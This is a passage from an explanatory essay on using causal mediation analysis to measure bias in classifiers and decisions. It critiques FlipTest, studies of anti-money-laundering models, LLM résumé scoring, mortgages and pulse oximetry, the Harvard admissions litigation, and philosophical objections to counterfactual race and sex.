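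Dropping the column was unnecessary for the direct component. By their definition, this component compares each white defendant who didn't reoffend with the same defendant after changing race but leaving convictions and everything else the same. A single swap of race in those rows is enough to measure it. Only the indirect and spurious components need that restriction.

### Pairing people across groups

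*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) does not use a causal graph. It pairs each woman with a similar man using optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. The classifier then scores both. All the features can change together, and the man's row has a realistic combination of values because it resembles the men in the data.

With 100 women and 100 men and the original rates of experience, the pairing would match 30 experienced women with experienced men, 50 inexperienced women with inexperienced men, and the other 20 inexperienced women with experienced men. On average the men score 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18 higher, which equals the total effect.

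"Flipset" is Black and colleagues' term for the people whose decision changes. If the employer interviews applicants who score above 0.65, the flipset has 50 women: the 30 with experience and the 20 who have none but whose partners do. FlipTest also ranks the features that differ most within these pairs. This can reveal a subgroup that the classifier treats differently even if the overall rates for men and women are the same.

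However, the average difference across the pairs equals the raw gap between the groups, no matter how the method pairs people. In the example with two age groups, it would be 0.252, of which 0.072 is spurious. A woman is paired with a similar man, but his experience may differ from what hers would have been if she were male. FlipTest is therefore useful for finding people to look at more closely, but it doesn't estimate direct or indirect effects.

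### What recent applications measure

Five applications from 2025 and 2026 estimate direct and indirect effects by modelling, but only two of them study a model's predictions:

| Application | Outcome | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering | Whether a classifier flags a transaction | Model's prediction |
| Résumé screening | Score from a language model | Model's prediction |
| Mortgages | Whether the lender denies the loan | Real decision |
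| Intensive care | Whether and for how long a patient is ventilated | Real decision |
| Automated fairness reports | Mainly whether a person has a high income | Recorded outcome |

### Anti-money-laundering

*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* comes closest to the procedure above. It uses the classifier as the known function f and predicts the mediator with a tree-based regression. The data are 5.1 million simulated bank transactions, about 0.1% of which are labelled as laundering. The protected feature is the sending country, and the mediator combines the number and value of an account's transactions. The researchers constructed both the feature and the mediator, so the results for particular countries don't describe the real world.

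They tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and two neural networks that use the links between accounts, GIN and PNA. F1 measures how well each detects laundering, with and without the country and behaviour columns. The effects show how changing the sending country from the United States to another would alter the share of transactions flagged, relative to the share flagged if all of them came from the United States:

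| Model | F1 without the columns | F1 with them | Median direct effect | Median indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.01 | +0.51 |
| GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | +0.09 | −0.15 |

For a typical country, XGBoost would flag about 50% more transactions, almost entirely because of account behaviour. GIN's effects vary widely around their medians, with direct effects ranging from −0.79 for Canada to +5.90 for Saudi Arabia. GIN gained the most accuracy from the new columns and also had the largest direct effects, which the researchers see as an example of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the table of effects has no margins of error.

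Positivity is a more serious problem. The researchers inferred each account's country from its bank's name or, failing that, from the currency the bank used most. Each bank therefore belongs to one country, and XGBoost also receives the bank's identity as an input. Changing the country but not the bank creates a combination that never occurs in the data, such as a German bank in the United States.

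The simulated mediator values also raise doubts. The researchers keep the real behaviour value for transactions that already come from the country being simulated. For all others they use the regression's prediction, which varies less than real values do. About 45% of the transactions come from the United States but fewer than 1% come from Austria, so the American scenario contains far more real values than the Austrian one. Some of the estimated indirect effect could come from this difference. It might explain why XGBoost's indirect effects are between 0.45 and 0.63 for 18 of the 21 countries, but so might the fact that American accounts are more active than the rest.

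The neural networks estimate a slightly different effect, because the researchers changed the country for many linked transactions at once. They left the links unchanged, although changing the country might alter who trades with whom.

### Résumé screening by language models

In *PopResume*, Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using US survey data to keep realistic relationships between gender, race, age, education and experience. Four language models scored the résumés' text from 0 to 100, and four models that can read images scored the résumés with and without a photo. Testing gender and race for each model, format and occupation gave 120 cases. They estimated the effects with a doubly robust method, which combines a model of the scores with weights that balance the groups and tolerates errors in one of the two. They calculated 95% intervals from 500 bootstrap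 samples.

In 6 of the 120 cases, significant direct and indirect effects cancelled out. For example, when GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, being male had a direct effect of −0.88 points and an indirect effect of +0.85, for a total of −0.03. Indirect effects could also partly cancel each other. When Llama 3.1 scored accountants, being male added 2.0 points through education and experience but subtracted 3.0 through name and address.

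Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. For construction labourers, for example, the direct effect of being male on InternVL2's scores was 0.14 points without a photo and 7.36 with one.

The direct effects without photos are harder to explain. Yu and colleagues found them in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé didn't state gender or race, and concluded that the models inferred these from other details, such as names. But an effect through the name is indirect. Once the name, address, education, experience and age are fixed, nothing else in the résumé depends on the applicant's gender or race, so the true direct effect should be zero.

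Coarse categories may explain the discrepancy. To estimate the effects, Yu and colleagues sorted first names into a few categories, such as typically male, typically female and neutral. Men and women in the neutral category still have different names, and the analysis would count any effect of that difference on a model's output as direct. Positivity is also weak, because few men have typically female names.

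Yu and colleagues could have avoided some of this by simulation. Their program generates the names and experience, so they could have drawn new values for each applicant, rewritten the résumé and had the model score it again. Instead, they used the existing data to estimate how scores depend on the applicants' characteristics. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their method recovers a known bias, and suggest building deliberately biased models to test this.

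### Mortgage decisions

Rajamanickam studied lenders' real decisions on home loans in New York State in 2022. The data cover 82,721 white and 6,744 Black applicants, whose denial rates were 9.5% and 17.0%. The mediators were debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score. These are the interventional effects of race, estimated from a sample of 30,000 applications:

| Effect | Percentage points | 95% interval |
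|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 | – |
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

Debt-to-income ratio accounts for the largest share of the indirect effect, 2.4 points.

Nobody can query the lenders like a classifier, so hidden causes of both finances and denials matter. The assumptions that Yu, Ge and Elwert list for interventional effects rule out such causes. Rajamanickam claims that interventional effects allow for them, giving the example of neighbourhood disinvestment, which can reduce savings and also lead to biased appraisals. But Rajamanickam's proof treats the denial rate among applicants with certain finances as the rate that would result from giving people those finances, and a hidden common cause can make these rates differ.

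Another weakness is that the data don't include credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate when a loan was approved and from the stated reasons for denial when it was rejected. The denial therefore helps determine the mediator that is supposed to explain it, which can inflate the indirect effect. Rajamanickam treats the error in the inferred scores as ordinary measurement error, which would make the effect look smaller.

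The paper also describes the 1.9 points as a lower bound on the natural direct effect, on the assumption that worse finances never help an applicant. An example shows that this assumption does not guarantee a lower bound. Suppose half the applicants would have poor finances whatever their race. Lenders deny them either way, but if their finances were good, lenders would deny them only if they were Black. The other half have good finances and always get the loan. Race has no natural direct effect on anyone. But random draws would give half of the first group good finances, and race would then matter for them. The interventional direct effect is therefore 25 percentage points, so it is not a lower bound on the natural direct effect, which is zero.

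### Oxygen readings in intensive care

Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to overestimate it in patients with dark skin. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this error affects decisions to put patients on a ventilator. They compared Black patients' treatment with the treatment they would have received if their oxygen measurements had been those of white patients whose other clinical results were the same.

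| Data | Admissions | Effect on the share ventilated | Effect on time ventilated |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, hospitals across the US | 37,222 | −0.21 points | +2.3 hours |
| MIMIC-IV, one Boston hospital | 4,897 | −0.46 points | +7.4 hours |

The path through oxygen measurements had little effect on whether Black patients received ventilation, but it lengthened their time on ventilation. Leaving out the other clinical results could exaggerate the effect or reverse its direction. Zhang and colleagues also tested their estimator on simulated data with known effects, including data modelled on real patients, and its errors shrank as the samples grew.

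The estimates don't isolate the oximeter's error, because the oxygen measurements also include the more accurate arterial blood test. Real differences in patients' oxygen levels therefore contribute to the result. The effect would also be impossible to identify if a hidden cause influenced both the oxygen measurements and the other clinical results.

The reported intervals look too narrow. The interval for the 7.4-hour estimate in Boston is 6.9 to 7.9 hours, although ventilation times vary widely and the data include fewer than 5,000 admissions. This interval may reflect the uncertainty in the average of the 500 bootstrap results instead of the spread between them. If so, a proper interval would be about 22 times as wide (roughly the square root of 500) and would include zero.

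### Automated fairness reports

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* presents FairMind, a program that computes direct, indirect and spurious effects and uses a language model to write a report on the results. The user chooses the protected feature, the outcome, the mediators and the confounders. FairMind analyses the outcomes recorded in a data set, so its results describe the data, not a classifier trained on them.

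Two of the paper's own examples show how much the user's choices matter. Both use US census data to study how being female instead of male affects the chance of a low income:

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Family relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Raw gap | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |
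| Total effect | Most of the gap | 0.5 points |
| Spurious effect | A small part of the gap | 16.8 points |

The first analysis suggests substantial direct discrimination against women, while the second finds almost no effect of sex at all.

Neither choice of confounders is convincing. Sex can influence education, which would make education a mediator. The relationship column is worse, because its categories include "husband" and "wife". Adjusting for it requires the incomes of female husbands and male wives, who are nearly or entirely absent from the data. FairMind adds one imaginary case to every possible combination of values, so it still returns a number for groups with no real people in them. The near-zero total effect in the second analysis may therefore result more from how the program fills empty categories than from women's incomes.

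## What do the estimates show about bias?

A swap can show that a classifier's predictions depend on a feature, but not that this dependence makes one group of people fare worse or that such a result is unfair. Openja and colleagues call any feature whose swap moves the predictions far enough "potentially bias-inducing", a term that makes it easy to confuse these three claims.

### From influence to unfairness

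In the heart-disease data, swapping the type of chest pain had one of the largest impacts on the predictions, so chest pain counts as potentially bias-inducing. But doctors want a heart-disease model to use chest pain, and a model without it would probably be worse for every group of patients.

A strong response doesn't imply a gap between groups, either. If a score adds up its inputs, the gap that one column creates between two groups is

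gap = weight of the column × difference between the groups' averages

In the first hiring score, f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.4m, experience has a weight of 0.4 and is 20 percentage points more common among men, so it creates a gap of 0.08. If equal shares of women and men had experience, it would create no gap, but swapping it would still change each person's score by 0.4. A classifier can also respond to sex without producing a gap. For example, the employer looking for trainees used a score that favoured men directly but penalised experience, which was more common among men, and the two effects cancelled out.

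A single swap of the sex column comes closest to evidence about groups. If the analyst keeps the sign of the score change, the swap shows that women would score 0.1 higher with "male" in that column. This difference is the direct part of the gap between women and men.

Whether a gap is unfair depends on a standard from outside the data. Openja and colleagues mention car insurers that charge men more because men have more accidents. The European Union has prohibited this since December 2012, but many US states allow it. Swapping the sex values fed to an insurer's model would give the same estimate under either law.

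Openja and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by letting experts in each field decide which influences are acceptable. This is sensible, but a ranking by size is a poor starting point. In an accurate classifier, the features at the top will often be the best legitimate predictors, such as chest pain, while even a small weight on race may be unlawful. Ranking features by the gap they create between groups would be more useful, but it would require someone to name the groups, and the method's main attraction is that it avoids this step.

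The experts' answer can also change while the model stays the same. Openja and colleagues say that US law permits some race-conscious college admissions, which they give as an example of an acceptable use of a sensitive feature. The journal accepted their paper in October 2023, less than four months after the Supreme Court ruled against the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

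### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that doesn't mention the attribute puts one group at a disadvantage. An employer can defend such a rule as a business necessity, but may still lose if another rule would serve the same purpose with less impact. Researchers often read a direct effect as disparate treatment and an indirect effect as disparate impact, so an indirect effect may be justified.

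Interpreting direct effects as disparate treatment works fairly well. If a classifier has a sex column and a nonzero natural direct effect, it gives different scores to some people who differ only in that column. But a direct effect of zero doesn't rule out disparate treatment, which also depends on the employer's purpose. An employer could replace the sex column with first names to keep favouring men. The whole effect of sex would then be indirect, but the employer would still be treating women differently on purpose.

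Indirect effects are harder to interpret. Suppose a column adds 0.4 to the score, and 30% of one group and 50% of another have it. The gap is always 0.08, but it can arise in very different ways:

| What the column records | Why the groups differ | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience that the job requires | Sex affects which careers people choose | 0.08 | 0 |
| Experience that the job requires | Other employers turned women away | 0.08 | 0 |
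| An "excellent" rating from the employer's own supervisors | Supervisors gave women lower ratings for equal work | 0.08 | 0 |
| A parent who attended the college | Few students of the other race attended in the parents' time | 0 | 0.08 |

The usual reading fits the first row. The employer can argue that the job needs experience, and a court can examine the argument. The estimate doesn't show whether the job needs experience, and it would be the same for a trainee post that needs none.

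In the second row, the employer has the same defence, because it didn't cause the shortage of experienced women. Someone concerned with fairness in society might still object that the score passes on other employers' discrimination. Mediation analysis can't settle this, because it measures how much women's experience would change if they were men, not whether the reason for the change is acceptable.

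The supervisors' ratings are a worse fit, because this employer has already treated women differently before the classifier scores anyone. The effect is indirect only because the analyst treats the classifier alone as the decision. If the analyst also counted the supervisors as part of the decision, the same 0.08 would be part of the direct effect.

In the last row, race has no effect on the score. An applicant's race doesn't cause a parent to have attended the college. Race and the parent's attendance both depend on family history, so the whole gap is spurious, but the college's preference for alumni's children still creates it. Higher Ed Dive, a news site, reported on a working paper that traced much of the difference in admission rates between white and Asian-American students to such preferences.

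The law requires a different causal link from the one studied in mediation analysis. According to Zhang and Bareinboim, a plaintiff has to show a strong causal connection between the challenged practice and the disparity. The preference for alumni's children has that connection even though race doesn't cause anyone to be an alumnus's child. An auditor who reported only direct and indirect effects would therefore miss a disparity that might matter in court.

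### Biased labels and unequal errors

The formulas for the NDE and NIE include the classifier and the distributions of the mediators and background variables, but not the true outcome, such as whether a defendant reoffends. If two situations have the same classifier and the same inputs, all effects on the predictions are the same, even if the true outcomes differ.

The estimates can't distinguish biased labels from real differences in performance. Suppose managers rated employees who had taken career breaks 0.2 lower than their work deserved, and a classifier learned from these ratings to subtract 0.2 for a break. If career breaks had really reduced the quality of people's work by 0.2, training would have produced the same classifier. Swapping the career-break values would change the score by 0.2 in both cases, and if women take more breaks, the indirect effect of sex would also be the same.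 To tell the two cases apart, the employer needs evidence about performance that doesn't come from those managers.

Unequal error rates can also occur without any effect on the predictions. Suppose a classifier flags every defendant with a prior conviction, and half the people in each of two racial groups have one. Race has no influence on convictions, and the classifier doesn't use race, so its direct and indirect effects are both zero. But a conviction may be a better sign of future offending in one group than in the other:

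| Out of 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 25 |
| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged, and don't reoffend | 40 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 38% |

People in group B who won't reoffend are almost twice as likely to be flagged. Only comparing the flags with actual outcomes can reveal this disparity. Such a comparison showed that deleting age from the COMPAS data widened the racial gap in false positives.

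Zhang and Bareinboim make the same criticism of earlier causal measures, including natural effects. Their own measures compare people with the same true outcome, and the gap in error rates then divides exactly:

error gap = direct part − indirect part (reversed) − spurious part (reversed)

"Reversed" means that the part describes the change from group 1 back to group 0, which is why Pearl's formula for the total effect has a minus sign. The calculation also needs reliable outcome data. If the police record more of one group's offences, the recorded error rates will be misleading, and no causal decomposition of them can correct that.

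### The Harvard admissions case

In 2014, Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian-American applicants. Openja and colleagues cite an example from the group's expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono. As Courthouse News reported, he estimated that changing only an Asian-American applicant's race could raise a 25% chance of admission to as much as 95%.

Arcidiacono calculated these chances with a logistic regression that predicted admission from applicants' records. Changing race in the regression is a single swap, but the regression is only a model of Harvard's decisions, and nobody can query the admissions committee. A trained classifier's inputs are known, whereas the experts here had to choose which inputs to include, and their choices largely determined the result.

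The example also depends on the applicant. In a logistic regression without interactions, changing race multiplies the odds of admission by a fixed factor. Arcidiacono's figures imply factors of about 1.7 for a change to white, 10 for Hispanic and 57 for African-American. Applying them to an applicant with a 1% chance gives much smaller changes:

| Race entered in the regression | Applicant in the example | Applicant with a 1% chance |
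|---|---|---|
| Asian-American | 25% | 1% |
| White | 36% | 1.7% |
| Hispanic | 77% | 9% |
| African-American | 95% | 37% |

The difference between an Asian-American and a white applicant falls from 11 percentage points to 0.7. Since Harvard rejects most applicants, the average difference across all of them is much closer to 0.7 than to 11, so the example exaggerates the typical effect.

Harvard's expert was David Card, another economist. Card (2018), in *Rebuttal Report of David Card*, argued that the apparent discrimination depended entirely on what Arcidiacono had left out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) compared their choices:

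| Choice | Arcidiacono | Card | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Excluded | Included | Considered both |
| Parents' occupation, intended career, staff interview | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Athletes, alumni's children and other favoured applicants | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Six years of applications | Pooled | Separate | Separate |
| Different effect of race for disadvantaged applicants | Included | Excluded | Included |

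The dispute over favoured applicants was about whether to include them in the analysis. They made up about 30% of the admitted class, and Arcidiacono accepted that Harvard did not discriminate against the Asian Americans among them. Leaving them out focuses the analysis on the people who might have faced discrimination. The court thought it unlikely that Harvard would discriminate only against Asian Americans who were not favoured, and it preferred to look at the whole class.

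The dispute over parents' occupation was about confounding. An applicant's race doesn't determine what their parents do for a living, but the two are associated and admissions officers considered both. Arcidiacono objected that the occupation categories changed too much between years. Many parents listed in low-skill jobs one year would probably have counted as self-employed the next. Card fitted a separate regression for each year, and the court accepted this solution.

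The personal rating was the hardest case. Admissions officers used it to score qualities such as leadership, self-confidence and grit. Among applicants in the top tenth by grades and test scores, 22% of Asian Americans received one of the two highest ratings, compared with 30% of white, 34% of Hispanic and 47% of African-American applicants.

Arcidiacono excluded the rating because he believed race influenced it. The court accepted the general principle that controlling for a variable affected by race can hide part of the effect of race. By his estimate, an average Asian-American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a high rating, but would have had a 21.6% chance without racial preference. Suppose a high rating raises the chance of admission by 30 percentage points. The 3.8-point difference would then lower Asian-American applicants' chances of admission by about 1.1 points, and a regression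 that included the rating would attribute none of this reduction to race.

Card replied that excluding the rating creates the opposite error. Officers based the rating partly on essays and on the full text of recommendation letters, which the data didn't include. If white applicants had stronger letters, a regression without the rating would attribute their higher admission rate to race. By the available scores, about 43% of white applicants with the second-highest academic rating had very strong recommendations from their schools, compared with 37% of Asian Americans with the same rating.

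Card also accused Arcidiacono of inconsistency. When Asian Americans received higher academic and extracurricular ratings than the regressions predicted, Arcidiacono attributed this to strengths missing from the data, but he attributed their lower-than-predicted personal ratings to bias. Card's criticism is fair, although it doesn't show that the personal rating was unbiased. The court considered it possible that officers had a slight bias in favour of Asian Americans on the academic rating and against them on the personal one.

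In mediation analysis, the rating is a mediator if officers rate the same application differently depending on race. It also partly stands in for the essays and the full text of the letters, which the data don't contain. A regression that includes the rating hides any bias in it, while one that excludes it leaves some real differences between applications uncontrolled. Neither regression can isolate the effect of race on Harvard's decisions unless one of these problems is negligible.

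The court therefore used Card's regression with Arcidiacono's interaction for disadvantage, and looked at the results with and without the personal rating. In both versions, being Asian-American lowered the chance of admission by well under one percentage point on average. The effect was statistically significant only without the rating. The court found that the difference in personal ratings had not been "fully and satisfactorily explained", but thought most of it probably came from recommendations, high-school achievements or real differences between applicants.

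The court also stated that race counted as a direct cause only if it acted within Harvard's own process. It acknowledged that bias in high schools might affect who becomes class president or team captain, and so lower some applicants' chances, but it did not hold Harvard responsible for bias in the material Harvard received. The table of hiring examples likewise separates supervisors who work for the employer from other employers who turned women away.

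The court ruled for Harvard in September 2019, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020. On June 29, 2023, the Supreme Court ruled six to two that Harvard's use of race in admissions was unconstitutional, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Harvard Crimson reported that this decision left in place the lower court's finding that Harvard had not illegally discriminated against Asian Americans. The majority instead objected to race-conscious admissions in general.

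Harvard had never denied considering race. The district court estimated that race was decisive for about 45% of the African-American and Hispanic students it admitted, and held that considering race was a lawful way to achieve diversity. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court majority, objected that the admissions programmes used race negatively, relied on stereotypes and had no clear end point. Sotomayor (2023), dissenting in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, argued that the Constitution's guarantee of racial equality allows race-conscious means. A more accurate estimate of the effect of race would not have resolved this disagreement about what equality requires.

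### Can race or sex be changed on its own?

Arcidiacono's example assumes that "the same applicant, but white" describes something definite. The statistician Paul Holland questioned this kind of claim in 1986. He held that a cause must be something an experimenter could change, at least in principle, as a doctor can give or withhold a drug. He did not count race and sex as causes because they are attributes of a person.

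Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the problem is more than the practical difficulty of changing a person's race. The title refers to a television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy disguises himself as a white man. Disguises and fictitious résumés can get around the practical difficulty, but they treat race as a marker that one can change on otherwise identical people. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this leaves out the social meanings and practices that make race what it is.

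Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that the same is true of sex. A causal graph might have an arrow from sex to time spent caring for children. But expectations about who cares for children may be part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, rather than a separate effect of being one. If so, changing sex while keeping everything else the same is not well defined.

This matters most for indirect effects. To calculate the NIE for a woman with two years' experience, the analyst needs the experience she would have had as a man. "As a man" could mean that she had been male since birth, with a different upbringing and education, or only that employers had taken her for a man since graduation. These could lead to different amounts of experience, and the notation M(1) could refer to either.

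*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) applies the objection to fairness in machine learning. It criticises Pearl's use of the court ruling on what would have happened if an employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same", because this treats race as only skin colour or physical appearance. If race also includes a person's position in society, very little else could stay the same.

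Kohler-Hausmann's second objection would apply even if the counterfactual were clear. She calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. Detecting it therefore requires an account of what the racial categories mean in a society and a moral theory of fairness, as well as a measurement of cause and effect.

Dividing an effect into separate routes doesn't avoid this requirement. As an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes the method, an analyst still switches race between white and black at the top of a diagram, then keeps only the effects along routes "deemed 'fair.'" The diagram can't show which routes are fair. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a gap that comes through education is acceptable, and people who agree on every arrow may disagree about this.

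These objections are more convincing against defining discrimination in terms of effects than against using effects as evidence of it. If employers reply less often to identical résumés with typically Black names, that is a good reason to suspect discrimination under almost any theory. US courts also use counterfactuals. In a 2020 case against the cable company Comcast, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff suing under a federal civil rights law must show that the loss would not have occurred but for race. But another essay in Phenomenal World points out that a court's use of a counterfactual test doesn't settle whether it is the right moral test.

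### Changing the perception or the column

One response, proposed by James Greiner and Donald Rubin in 2011, is to study the effect of perceived race. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it, for example by altering the name on a résumé. Everything that happened before the employer saw the résumé, including the applicant's education, is then background and stays the same. Studying the category recorded on a form works similarly, if decision-makers see the form.

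This covers indirect effects as well as the direct effect. At Harvard, an officer's perception of an applicant's race could have influenced the personal rating, which then influenced admission. That would be an indirect effect of perceived race, and it is well defined because every step comes after the perception. Such a study does not cover effects on the applicant's schooling or earlier career.

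Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) dispute this approach too. They note that it is the predominant view in research on causal inference, and that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. They object that people often don't perceive race separately from other things that matter to the decision. An interviewer may see the same manner as confident in one applicant and aggressive in another. It is then unclear whether to hold the perceived aggression fixed or count it as part of perceiving race.

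Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that researchers treat race as a bundle of components, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, and study the ones they can change. The effect of each component is then clearer, but none of these effects alone can be taken as the effect of race.

A simpler option with a trained classifier is to treat the input column itself as the thing that changes. A single swap replaces a 0 with a 1 in the sex column. This operation is well defined whatever sex is, and it doesn't require a theory of what a woman's life would have been like as a man. The difference f(1, m) − f(0, m) measures how the classifier's output changes when only that entry changes. Holland's and Kohler-Hausmann's objections don't make this number ambiguous, but they do limit what it means, because the entry is only a record of a social category.

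This reply works only for direct effects. Editing the sex column doesn't change anyone's experience, so the edit has no indirect effect through experience. To estimate an indirect effect, the analyst has to consider how sex affects people's careers, and the objections apply in full to that effect. The reply also requires a sex column to edit. When a language model reads résumés, like those in *PopResume*, the only indication of sex may be a name, and changing the name can also suggest a different age or social class.

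An analyst who accepts the objections can still use a model of the mediators, but has to describe the result differently. For the first hiring score, the analyst can say that giving women the same rate of experience as men would raise their average score by 0.08. This describes the effect of changing women's experience, which training or different hiring could do, and it doesn't depend on what any woman's career would have been if she were a man.
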